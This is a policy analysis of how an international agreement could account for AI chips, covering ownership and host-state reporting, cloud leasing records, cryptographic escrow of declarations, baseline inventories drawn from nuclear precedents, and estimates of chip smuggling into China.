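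States could also exploit any difference between their counting methods. If State A counted by territory and State C by ownership, the 900,000 H100e that State A's companies own in State C would appear in neither account. Those chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two weeks.

### Host states outside the agreement

IAEA safeguards apply to nuclear material based on territory and control, regardless of who owns it. When material crosses a border, the exporting state is responsible for it until the importing state takes responsibility, which must happen by the time the shipment arrives.

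This arrangement works because nearly every state has a safeguards agreement, but an AI agreement might begin with only a few members. If State C stayed out, a purely territorial rule would leave 1.4 million H100e, an eighth of the total in the ledger, in no national account. A clause like the IAEA's "under its control anywhere" would cover chips that a member government operated abroad, but a government doesn't necessarily control what a private company does with servers in another country. The agreement would have to make members explicitly responsible for their companies' chips in non-member states.

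With that addition, States A and B would report the 1.1 million H100e that their companies own in State C. They would also have to report rentals, because State B's developers use another 200,000 that belong to State C's own companies. Only the 100,000 that State C both owns and uses would then go unreported. But inspectors would still have no right to enter the buildings, so they could check these reports only against purchase records, contracts and what they could observe from outside.

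Members could instead allow chips into a non-member state only if it admitted inspectors to the sites that received them. India, Israel and Pakistan already accept IAEA inspection of particular nuclear facilities and supplies, though they never joined the non-proliferation treaty. A host that wanted foreign investment in data centres might accept a similar arrangement without joining the agreement.

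Members would have some leverage over a host that refused. Under the November rule, the United States may impose import restrictions or tighter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. Tan expects host governments to object, because checks on customers cost them revenue and extend American authority over infrastructure in their territory. Some data centres might switch to Chinese chips, although Tan notes that China currently has few to export. If the United States and China both belonged to the agreement and both refused to supply unmonitored sites, hosts would find it much harder to exploit the rivalry between them.

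### Matching reports from the host, owner and user

The most promising compromise is for the host state to declare all chips on its territory, and for the owner's and user's states to report the same chips too. Only one of these reports would count towards any given limit, and the others would serve as checks. The host's report is the natural one to count for a limit on the number of chips. For a limit on chip use, the parties could add up the reports from users' states.

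Nine states, including China, Japan and the United States, already publish similar accounts for civil plutonium. Under guidelines they agreed in 1997, each state reports every year how much plutonium is on its territory, how much of that belongs to foreign owners, and how much of its own plutonium is abroad. Japan reports having several times as much plutonium in Britain and France as at home. The guidelines are voluntary and do not provide for inspections, so they are more a precedent for the form of the reports than for how to check them.

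In the ledger, State C would declare 1.4 million H100e on its territory. The owners' reports should add up to the same total, with 900,000 from State A, 200,000 from State B and 300,000 from State C itself. So should the users' reports, with 300,000 from State A, 1 million from State B and 100,000 from State C. If State B reported only 700,000, inspectors would find 300,000 H100e with no reported user and could ask the data centres who was renting them. Totals could still match if two errors cancelled out, so the reports should also identify the site and the chips involved.

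This check works best when the owner and the user come from rival states. State B would need to enlist or deceive State A's companies to conceal the 600,000 H100e it rents from them. The 200,000 that State B's companies own and use in State C are easier to hide, because only the host, State C, reports on them independently. If State C depended on State B for investment, it might not look closely. Inspectors should therefore give priority to sites where the owner and user have the same nationality and the host has a reason to protect them.

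The reports are also less independent than they appear. A government usually learns which chips its companies rent abroad by asking those companies, and they may pass on the provider's figures. If the provider has recorded the wrong customer, the owner's and user's reports can match even though both are wrong.

### What cloud companies would have to record

For matching to work, a cloud company would have to record each customer's legal name, headquarters, ultimate parent company and main owners. It would also have to record how many chips each customer rented, which models they were, where they were located, when the lease started and ended, and whether the customer could sublet them. Customers will want many of these details kept confidential.

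US regulations already require parts of this. A 2024 programme for approved foreign data centres required operators to report twice a year on the chips they had received and how they were using them (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). A January 2026 rule requires buyers of certain advanced chips in China to screen their remote customers (Federal Register, 2026). The November rule makes data centres investigate whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control their customers. But cloud companies have been reluctant to publish such information. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their capacity served Chinese firms, and none would say.

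Resellers are the main difficulty. Epoch notes that Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. The smaller company may record Microsoft as the user, while Microsoft records an AI developer, so the same chips can appear twice in the users' reports. Inspectors could avoid this by giving each batch of chips a number that every reseller had to pass on, and counting only the last customer in the chain. But each extra reseller could make a mistake or lie. US officials are investigating a Singapore firm, Megaspeed, on suspicion of supplying computing power to Chinese customers.

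According to Tan, customers can also hide by renting through shell companies, disguising their internet addresses and spreading their work over several providers. Spreading the work defeats a threshold that applies to each provider separately. Five unconnected providers could each rent 700 H100s to the same customer without reaching the US threshold, but together the chips could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in a year if the customer used them efficiently across five sites. To add the leases together, somebody would need records from all the providers and would have to recognise that five differently named customers had the same owner.

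Quarterly reports may also miss short leases. A developer who rented 100,000 H100s for 12 days between two reports could complete 10²⁶ FLOP and return the chips before the second report. Averaged over the quarter, the lease would amount to only about 13,000 chips. Providers would therefore need to report each customer's peak capacity and total chip-hours, as well as the number of chips rented on the reporting date.

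Long leases are easier to handle. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years, which may be most of a chip's useful life. The parties could treat any lease of more than a year much like ownership, entering it in the register once and updating the entry only when the terms changed. For shorter leases, inspectors would need up-to-date records from every large provider, including those in states that had not joined the agreement.

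## Declaring chips without revealing commercial and military secrets

A complete register of a country's AI chips would interest rival companies, foreign armies and saboteurs as well as inspectors. A government that expects the register to leak may refuse to compile it, or may leave out its most sensitive sites. The parties therefore must agree on how much detail each entry contains, who may read it and when.

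### What each field reveals

A useful declaration would add the owner and the date of the count to the fields in the MIRI draft's register.

| Field | Why inspectors need it | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Site | To visit and count | A target for attack or sabotage, or the address of a secret facility |
| Model | To convert chips into the agreed unit | What the owner has managed to buy, and which hardware flaws to exploit |
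| Number | To add up the national account | How much computing power a company or army has |
| Serial numbers | To avoid counting one chip twice | The dealer who supplied the chip, including a smuggler |
| Owner and main user | To assign the chip to a state | A cloud company's customers and partners |
| Date | To compare one period with the next | How quickly the owner is expanding |
| Connections | To see which chips can work together | The design of the cluster, and whether it suits training |

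The fields in a chip declaration reveal more together than separately. A competitor who knows the model and number of a company's chips can work out the largest training run the company could finish by a given date. Sequential serial numbers can also reveal a manufacturer's output. An inspectorate could prevent this by assigning each chip a random identifier.

Baker and colleagues consider it less sensitive to declare who owns chips than how owners use them, because declarations of use would contain model weights and algorithms. They accept that an enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and Baker and colleagues think deterrence and physical shielding could reduce the danger. The comparison is less reassuring for a state that can't retaliate. Missile silos are also built to survive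 an attack, while most data centres are ordinary industrial buildings.

### How existing treaties protect declarations

The IAEA's model text requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets and to ask for no more information than it needs. A state can keep especially sensitive plant drawings on its own premises, where inspectors may read them but not take them away. The Additional Protocol adds *managed access*, which lets the host restrict what inspectors see to protect proprietary information, as long as inspectors can still establish that there is no undeclared nuclear activity at the site.

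These rules have not prevented leaks. The agency's confidential reports on Iran regularly reach journalists soon after member governments receive them. A more serious breach came to light in 1999, when American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used a UN commission's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. A state asked to admit chip inspectors could cite that case as a reason to refuse.

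The American and Russian missile treaties restricted detailed data mainly to the two governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that START I included a classified agreement on exchanging site coordinates and diagrams. Under its successor, New START, the two sides exchanged full databases twice a year and published overall totals. They gave locations to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, or roughly a mile. During an inspection, the host could cover the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their shape. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Each government kept the data it had already received, and a country that declared its chips would find it just as hard to take that information back.

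The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for inspecting a suspicious site. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random, and to limit chemical analysis to whether particular substances are present. A data centre could adapt most of this by blanking its screens and covering everything except the chips that inspectors had chosen. The convention's inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical companies, which suggests that firms can tolerate inspection. But no member has requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well the strictest protections would work in a real dispute.

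### Committing to a list before showing it

All these protections depend on the recipient keeping a secret. Cryptography allows a state to commit to a complete list without handing it over. Glaser and Philippe explored this idea in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017) as a way to encourage nuclear states to make early declarations, which most were reluctant to do. Philippe, Glaser and Felten applied it to North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). The United States wanted a full list of nuclear sites at the start of negotiations, and North Korea had reason to fear that the listed sites would become targets if the talks failed.

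The method uses a *hash function*, a calculation that turns any message into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same message always gives the same hash, but a small change to the message gives a very different hash. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly recover a message from its hash or find two messages with the same hash.

Suppose a state has four facilities. This example replaces the hash function with a much weaker rule that a reader can check on a calculator: multiply the first number by 31 and the second by 57, add the results, and take the remainder after dividing by 997. The state chooses a secret random number for each facility and combines it with the number of chips there.

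| Facility | Chips | Random number | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12,000 | 481 | 617 |
| East | 5,000 | 127 | 725 |
| South | 800 | 902 | 442 |
| West | 30,000 | 366 | 721 |

The state then applies the same rule to pairs of hashes. North and East (617 and 725) give 632, while South and West (442 and 721) give 961. Combining 632 and 961 gives 591. Cryptographers call this structure a *Merkle tree* and the final number its root. The state publishes only the root, 591.

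Later, an inspector asks to see the entry for South. The state reveals South's chip count, 800, and random number, 902, along with West's hash, 721, and the combined hash for North and East, 632. From these the inspector calculates South's hash, 442, then the combined hash for South and West, 961, and then the root, 591, which matches the published root. This shows the inspector that South's entry was in the original list, without revealing how many chips the other facilities hold. If the state had claimed 600 chips at South with the same random number, the inspector would have calculated a root of 227 instead of 591.

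With such a weak rule, the state could cheat. A count of 600 chips would also give a hash of 442 if the state changed South's random number to 556, and the root would still match. Modern hash functions rule this out in practice. Finding two messages with the same 256-bit hash by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 3 × 10³⁸. Bitcoin miners together compute around 10²¹ hashes per second, so they would need about 10 billion years.

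The random numbers keep the entries secret. When the state opened South's entry, it had to show West's hash. Without a random number in that hash, a rival could try every count from 1 to 100,000 and see which one matched.

A real entry would hold the full declaration for a site. Philippe and colleagues nest the data in levels, so that a state can first show a site's location and type, and reveal the inventory only when an inspection is due. They also include a random number from the other side, which proves that the state made its commitment after receiving that number. A state could even give each chip its own entry. With 5 million chips, it would need to supply only 23 hashes, less than a kilobyte of data, to open one entry.

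In 2017, researchers broke SHA-1, a once widely used hash function, by producing two different documents with the same hash. Philippe and colleagues therefore suggest combining several functions so that the commitment stays secure as long as one of them does. American and Chinese negotiators could each contribute a function that their own government trusts.

### What the commitment doesn't prove

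The root proves that the state has not changed its list since publishing it, but not that the list is correct or complete, because a false list also produces a root. Inspectors still have to visit a facility to find out whether it holds 800 chips.

Philippe and colleagues propose a way to partly check whether a declaration is complete. They lay a grid over North Korea, with lines one minute apart, and give each of its 151,200 points an entry in the tree. Most entries record that nothing is there. If the United States suspects an undeclared site, it sends the coordinates, and North Korea opens the corresponding entry. If the entry is empty, North Korea has to accept a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden is happening there. North Korea can't add the site to the list after learning that it has been found. But someone must first suspect the right place, so the grid doesn't solve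 the problem of undeclared stocks.

Declarations would have to give locations more precisely for chips than for missiles. A square one minute of arc across can contain a whole district of data centres, as in northern Virginia, so the declaration would have to list individual buildings. The agreement would also have to stop states from padding their lists. If a state listed every warehouse in the country as a possible chip site, it could claim to have declared any place where a rival later found chips. Publishing the number of listed sites that hold chips, and visiting some of those sites, would make this harder.

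The order in which the state opens its entries also matters. Philippe and colleagues note that random selection would give the United States more confidence, but that North Korea might prefer to begin with sites that are already known or less sensitive. If the state chose the order, it could open true entries for years and leave the agreement before reaching any false ones. In a chip agreement, the entries should therefore be chosen by inspectors or with a public random number. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) proposes that a state demonstrate a limit on its deployed missiles by using public random numbers to select which silos it must show empty to satellites. Satellites can't count the chips in a building, so inspectors would have to visit the selected sites.

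Chips also move, whereas the North Korean plan assumes a freeze in which weapons stay where they are. States could keep the list up to date by making a new commitment every 90 days and recording transfers in between. Each signed commitment could include the hash of the previous one, which would prevent a state from rewriting an earlier quarter's list to explain a later gap.

### Reporting only a total

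Some states may be willing to report a national total but not the figures behind it. Taken alone, such a total is almost impossible to check. A second type of commitment allows the state to prove that its hidden entries add up to the total it reports. For a facility with m chips, the state chooses a random number r and publishes

C = gᵐ × hʳ mod p

where g, h and p are public numbers and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. Multiplying two such commitments adds the hidden numbers, because exponents add. In the four-facility example, the chips total 47,800 and the random numbers 1,876. The state reveals those two sums. The inspector multiplies the four published commitments and checks that the result equals g⁴⁷⁸⁰⁰ × h¹⁸⁷⁶ mod p, without learning what any single facility holds.

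A dishonest state could invent a fifth facility with minus 20,000 chips, which would lower its total to 27,800. The state must therefore also supply a *zero-knowledge proof* that no entry is negative. Such a proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Another could show that the total is below the cap without disclosing the total. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs to show that secret warhead records comply with a treaty's limits. Under their protocol, each side can also challenge the other's past commitments and verify selected entries.

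Such proofs take a lot of computation for AI training but should take little for a register. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving one step of a limited form of fine-tuning, on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, takes two to four minutes on an A100, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A proof about a register has to cover only a few million additions and comparisons.

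But the proof confirms only that the state's arithmetic is correct, not that its entries are true. If the state reports 800 chips at a site that holds 8,000, the proof will still succeed. Inspectors must therefore be able to open some entries and visit the sites. Reporting totals repeatedly also leaks information. If the national figure rises by 20,000 in a quarter when only one company opens a data centre, observers can guess how many chips that company installed.

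### Trusting a third party

A simpler arrangement is to give the full register to a neutral body, which would check it and report only its conclusions. Baker and colleagues think states may find it easier to trust a third party not to steal information or sabotage equipment. But this body would take longer to set up than inspection by a rival state, and it would lack a major power's intelligence services. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

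The two sides could also share a secure computer instead of relying on officials to keep secrets. Baker and colleagues describe a *trusted cluster* in which the inspecting state supplies and operates the machines, while the inspected state controls the room around them and limits what leaves it. The machines could read the whole register and output only a total and a list of entries to inspect. One or two servers would be enough for accounting, but monitoring what chips compute would take much more equipment because the cluster would have to rerun samples of the declared work. Ansari reports that Shavit favoured a jointly trusted cluster for checking training because zero-knowledge proofs were too inefficient at that scale.

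### What is ready

States could set up a confidential registry quickly. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible in less than a year. Hash functions and Merkle trees are widely used in software, but governments lack experience using them with each other. The escrow proposed for North Korea's declaration has not been built, because talks collapsed in 2019 without a declaration.

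Automatic reporting by chips is less mature. Scher and Thiergart note that chips could report only their general location, which would hide a site's exact address, but in 2024 they expected secure versions to be at least two years away. Baker and colleagues illustrate the weakness of existing security features with Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. They also say that trusted clusters still have to be built.

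States can declare and count chips without special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres or a mutually verified data centre for confidential checks. They would need both to verify what the chips compute, which Harack and colleagues expect to be possible after five years of serious effort.

Work in 2026 has extended commitments from lists of chips to what the chips do. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose devices that hash all the data entering and leaving a data centre. An auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. In November, American, Chinese and other researchers published a joint study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and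 colleagues, 2026), which still found that methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research and testing.

### How much is secret already

Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that verification must not expose it. They call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements. Companies also have reason for caution, because a register could reveal their customers and expansion plans to competitors.

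Others think rivals can find out much of this anyway. An article in the defence and foreign policy magazine War on the Rocks points out that data centres and their power sources are visible from outside. According to the MIRI draft, intelligence agencies probably already know where the large ones are. Choussat and Khoja defend whole-lab inspection with a similar argument about the contents of AI laboratories.

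There is more public data about who owns AI chips than about where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has identified house only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so governments surely know more. Even so, the location of a small cluster may still be secret, whereas hiding the total holdings of Microsoft or Google would protect very little.

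A rival would also learn more from declarations than from its spies. An intelligence agency may suspect that a building contains chips without knowing how many, or whether it has missed another building nearby. A verified register is meant to remove much of that doubt, but an attacker would also want that certainty before a strike. The case for escrow is therefore strongest for smaller and military sites. Large commercial data centres could be declared openly with little risk.

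### Military sites

Nuclear safeguards concede more to militaries than the MIRI draft does, which would allow lighter inspections of sensitive sites. Under the IAEA's model text, a state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that its treaty obligations don't forbid, such as submarine fuel. It must still tell the agency the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material. Critics have long worried that a state could use this exemption to hide material for a bomb.

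A similar exemption for chips would be risky. A state with 10,000 H100-equivalents at uninspected military sites could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under four months. An exemption would have to cover fewer chips than the agreement is meant to detect, so under the strictest training limits the military could exempt almost none.

Counting military chips under tighter restrictions would be safer. The state could place these sites in the escrow and reveal each address only when inspectors selected it. Guards could cover the racks and carry the selected servers to a room outside the secret area, where inspectors would read the identifiers. Cameras on the entrances would help show that nobody had brought in chips from elsewhere. Inspectors would learn where the site was and roughly how many chips it held, but not what the chips were for. If an army regards the location or number as secret too, cryptography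 can delay disclosure, but a physical count would still require it.

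## Making the first declaration and testing whether it is complete

Suppose a state holds 5.05 million H100-equivalents when an agreement takes effect but declares only 5 million. Over the next year it adds 1 million, scraps 200,000 and reports both figures honestly. Its records then imply a stock of 5.8 million, inspectors find 5.8 million, and the account balances. The account will keep balancing every year, even though the state has 50,000 H100-equivalents that no inspector has seen, which could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under eight months.

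The baseline declaration, a state's first statement of what it holds, is the hardest step in chip accounting. Later checks compare one period with the next, so they repeat any omission in the baseline. An agreement that froze each state's holdings at its baseline would also reward exaggeration, because a state could declare 50,000 chips it didn't have and buy them afterwards. Inspectors can catch exaggeration by counting the declared chips, but they need evidence from outside the declaration to find omissions.

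### Three nuclear baselines

South Africa joined the non-proliferation treaty in July 1991 and sent the IAEA its first inventory that October. It had recently dismantled six nuclear bombs, though it did not admit this until March 1993. Inspectors had to work out how much highly enriched uranium the country could have made in a pilot plant that had run from the 1970s until 1990. They used the plant's operating records to compare the uranium-235 fed into the plant with the amounts in the product and the waste. Their early calculations left an apparent discrepancy, but in September 1993 the agency reported that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced.

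South Africa's government had offered access to any site, and staff helped explain the records. Even so, inspectors took about two years to check the past output of one small plant. The government had destroyed many of its weapons documents, but it had kept enough material records for inspectors to trace the uranium into the bombs and back out.

North Korea's declaration failed much faster. In May 1992 it reported having separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory and took samples of waste. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so inspectors could use the ratio between the two to work out when North Korea had last purified the material. The samples pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium didn't match the waste either, which meant there was more of both somewhere. Inspectors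 could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. When the IAEA asked in February 1993 to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared material in place, but Iraq's declaration was badly incomplete. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, and they uncovered a large secret enrichment programme, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha that they previously had no right to enter. Baker writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and that this drove policymakers to strengthen the system. The resulting Additional Protocol requires states to declare some places that hold no nuclear material, including buildings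 next to nuclear plants.

The South African case is encouraging for chip accounting in honest states with good records. The North Korean case is less encouraging, because the laboratory there kept physical traces of past work that the government couldn't easily remove, whereas chips leave no such traces in a building once they have been moved out. Inspectors would have to rely on records that other parties made at the time, such as a manufacturer's shipping list or a repair firm's log.

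### How a government would build the list

Most governments have no list of the AI chips in their territory. They would probably begin with a law requiring every owner above a certain size to register, and then use other records to find owners who had not registered.

Sellers' records are the most useful, because a few companies design nearly all AI chips. But the first buyer is often not the final owner. Nvidia sells many of its chips to firms that build them into servers and sell the servers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates reports that customers headquartered in Taiwan provided around 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in a recent year. Nvidia estimates that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from these customers came from hardware bound for the United States and Europe. Nvidia's annual report describes its figures for indirect customers as "an estimation based upon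 multiple factors". A government would therefore also need records from server makers, distributors and resellers.

Customs records can fill some of the gaps for imported chips, although they often list the value and weight of a shipment of servers without identifying the chips inside. Comparing imports with the chips on site can still reveal a discrepancy. According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. An investigator could ask Megaspeed to explain the difference of about 50,000. The difference doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch says it is possible that none of those chips reached China.

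Tax returns show large purchases too, because companies deduct the cost of equipment from their profits over several years. If a company claims deductions on a billion dollars' worth of servers but has registered no chips, an official should ask what the servers contain.

Electricity records are a rougher guide. Epoch infers from the disclosures of CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, that each H100 needs about 1,470 watts, including the rest of the computing equipment. It estimates 2,080 watts for a B200. A building that supplies 50 megawatts to its computers could hold about 34,000 H100s or 24,000 B200s, and the B200s would have well over one and a half times the computing power. An official could use electricity records to spot an unregistered data centre, or one with far too few registered chips for the power it uses, but could not fill in the register from them.

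Officials could correct errors in the paperwork by interviewing the technicians who build data centres and install servers, and asking each one which sites they have worked on. In South Africa, staff who had run the enrichment plant could explain odd entries in its records. Interviews about chips would be easier in one way, because most of the relevant staff did the work within the past few years.

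All owners would also have to report their holdings as of the same moment. Otherwise a shipment could appear in two reports or in none. Many chips are in transit or waiting to be installed at any time. Epoch estimates that CoreWeave owned about 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, of which 79,000 were waiting for a data centre to be ready. A baseline that covered only running data centres would have missed 15 per cent of the company's chips. Nvidia held inventory worth $21 billion, or about 30 per cent of a quarter's sales, and Epoch leaves this inventory out of its ownership figures.

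The work would be much easier if governments began before they had a treaty. Baker recommends setting up an initial, incomplete verification system whose gaps states could close quickly once they had the political will. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspections, for instance, covered research reactors before they covered every nuclear facility in a state. If a national register recorded chips when they were sold, inspectors would avoid much of the reconstruction they had to do in South Africa.

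### Declaring the largest clusters first

A government can list its ten largest data centres in an afternoon, but it may need months to find every cluster of a few dozen chips. The notes to the MIRI draft discuss staged deadlines that would allow for this by starting with data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents.

If states declared their largest sites first, inspectors could start work at once on sites whose existence nobody disputes. Intelligence agencies probably know about most of these sites already, so the early declarations would also test a state's honesty. A government that omitted a site its rival had photographed would lose credibility before the harder stages began.

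Later deadlines for smaller clusters would give states more time to hide them. An owner could also split a cluster of 12,000 chips into two of 6,000, so that both fell below the 10,000-chip threshold and had a later deadline. The parties could reduce these risks by banning all movement of chips from the first day, whatever the size of the cluster, and by collecting sellers' records in the first ten days. A state could also commit to its complete list at the start, using the cryptographic method proposed for North Korea, and reveal the entries in stages. But that would work only for chips the government already knew about. It would have to be allowed to add others later, and inspectors would have to judge whether it had just discovered them or had left them out and now feared being caught.

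### How much outsiders know

Epoch AI has the best public estimate of the world's stock, 20.2 million H100-equivalents (H100e). Of these, 15.7 million belong to identified companies, 1.12 million to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to others. Koopmanschap and Barten report these figures as numbers of "chips", but 1.12 million would be far too low as a count of Chinese-owned chips. Epoch AI's sales data from January 2026 list about 3 million chips that Nvidia and Huawei made for the Chinese market, with a combined capacity of 1.09 million H100e. The mislabelling doesn't affect calculations of computing power, but inspectors in China would have to count nearly three times as many chips as they would expect from the reported figure.

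No one has traced the 15.7 million chips individually, either. Most belong to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and Epoch estimates each company's share from financial data. Nvidia says roughly what proportion of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. Epoch divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates, checks the result against each company's capital spending, and converts the dollar amounts into numbers of chips.

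Even small assumptions in this method matter. Large customers pay less per chip, so they get more chips than their share of revenue implies. If they account for a share *h* of the market and receive a discount *d*, Epoch multiplies their estimated number of chips by:

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With half the market, the factor is about 1.03 at a discount of 5 per cent and about 1.06 at 10 per cent. These companies own roughly 7 million H100e of Nvidia chips, so the difference comes to about 200,000 H100e.

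Comparisons with company disclosures show larger errors. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales, its model estimated that Nvidia had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300) by October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive put the figure at 3 million. The difference would add more than a million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the same data, Epoch AI cut its estimate of one Amazon chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million because of a disclosure by Amazon. It also raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36 per cent after advice from experts. In April, according to its *Changelog* (2026) for chip ownership, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from the "other" category, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100e.

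These estimates are good for judging the size of an industry, and Epoch is unusually open about correcting them. But each correction was dozens of times larger than 32,000 H100e, which is enough to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Outside estimates can therefore show that a declaration is wildly wrong, but not that it is complete.

The 3.36 million H100e in the "other" category are the most obvious place to look for unknown owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the likely owners include smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, firms that buy their own chips, and research bodies such as the American national laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten think somebody could trace much of this group, leaving on the order of a million H100e unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is uncertain because it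 assumes that Epoch's model correctly allocates the other 15.7 million, and because it depends on Epoch's figure for Huawei's production, which comes from third-party analysts.

All these totals are for the end of 2025 and are already out of date. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million H100e by the end of 2026. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs alone came to 2 million H100e in the third quarter. A state that spent a year preparing its baseline would therefore have to declare more chips acquired during that year than chips it held at the start.

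### Chips smuggled into China

Smuggled chips are the best-studied example of a stock missing from official records. Epoch estimates that smugglers moved roughly 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods that start from opposite ends of the trade.

The *diversion* method starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains. Epoch collected allegations from indictments and news reports in 2024 and 2025, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of that capacity: the missing Megaspeed chips, and servers worth $2.5 billion that employees of the American server maker Supermicro allegedly diverted. Epoch reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then divides it by the share of smuggling it thinks has become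 public.

The share of smuggling that comes to light is largely a guess. Epoch's median is 25 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. It chose these values partly by comparison with tax evasion, where about 25 per cent of cases come to light, and corporate fraud, where 33 per cent do. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat smuggler can expose earlier shipments. If 150,000 H100e of the alleged diversions really reached China, and they represent 80 per cent of all smuggling, the total is about 190,000. At 25 per cent it is 600,000, and at 10 per cent it is 1.5 million. Epoch's own estimate by this method is 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

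The *resale* method estimates the number of smuggled chips from sales inside China. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch multiplies the number of sellers, which it puts between 38 and 150 for 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, usually between about 200 and 12,000. It then adds chips for buyers who arranged their own imports, assuming that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers. This gives an estimate of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

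Epoch combines the two methods by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion method. Averaging narrows the interval. That is reasonable if the two methods err independently, but the narrower interval is not new evidence about how many chips there are.

Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers 2024. ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

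| | CNAS, 2024 only | Epoch AI, 2024 only | ChinaTalk, through 2025 | Epoch AI, through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 | 169,000 | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100e | 103,000 | 159,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90 per cent range (H100e) | 13,000–599,000 | 64,000–419,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 294,000–1.6 million |

Epoch's total is 23 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47 per cent higher in H100e, because Epoch thinks the newest models made up a larger share of the smuggled chips. About half the chips in its estimate for 2025 are Blackwells. The agreement between the three studies is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch's resale method also follows CNAS.

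Adding Epoch's smuggling estimate to the 1.12 million H100e that Chinese owners acquired openly gives about 1.8 million, or 9 per cent of the world total. That roughly fits Epoch's more recent estimate from customs records, which puts China's share of the computing power sold since 2022 at about 10 per cent. But across the full range of Epoch's smuggling estimate, the Chinese stock at the end of 2025 could have been from 1.4 million to 2.7 million. If China had declared 1.5 million, neither American officials nor China could have shown from public evidence whether the declaration was complete.

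### Estimating what the register has missed

Inspectors can estimate how many clusters a register has missed by comparing it with a second list from different sources. Biologists use the same method to count fish: they mark some, release them, and see how many in a later catch carry the mark. If the register has n₁ clusters, the second list has n₂, and m clusters appear on both, the estimated total is:

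N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a register contains 2,000 clusters. Inspectors use information from repair firms, electricity connections and former employees to compile a second list of 300 clusters, and find 270 of these on the register. The estimated total is 2,000 × 300 / 270, or about 2,220, so around 220 clusters are probably missing from the register. Inspectors know where 30 of those are and can investigate why their owners didn't report them.

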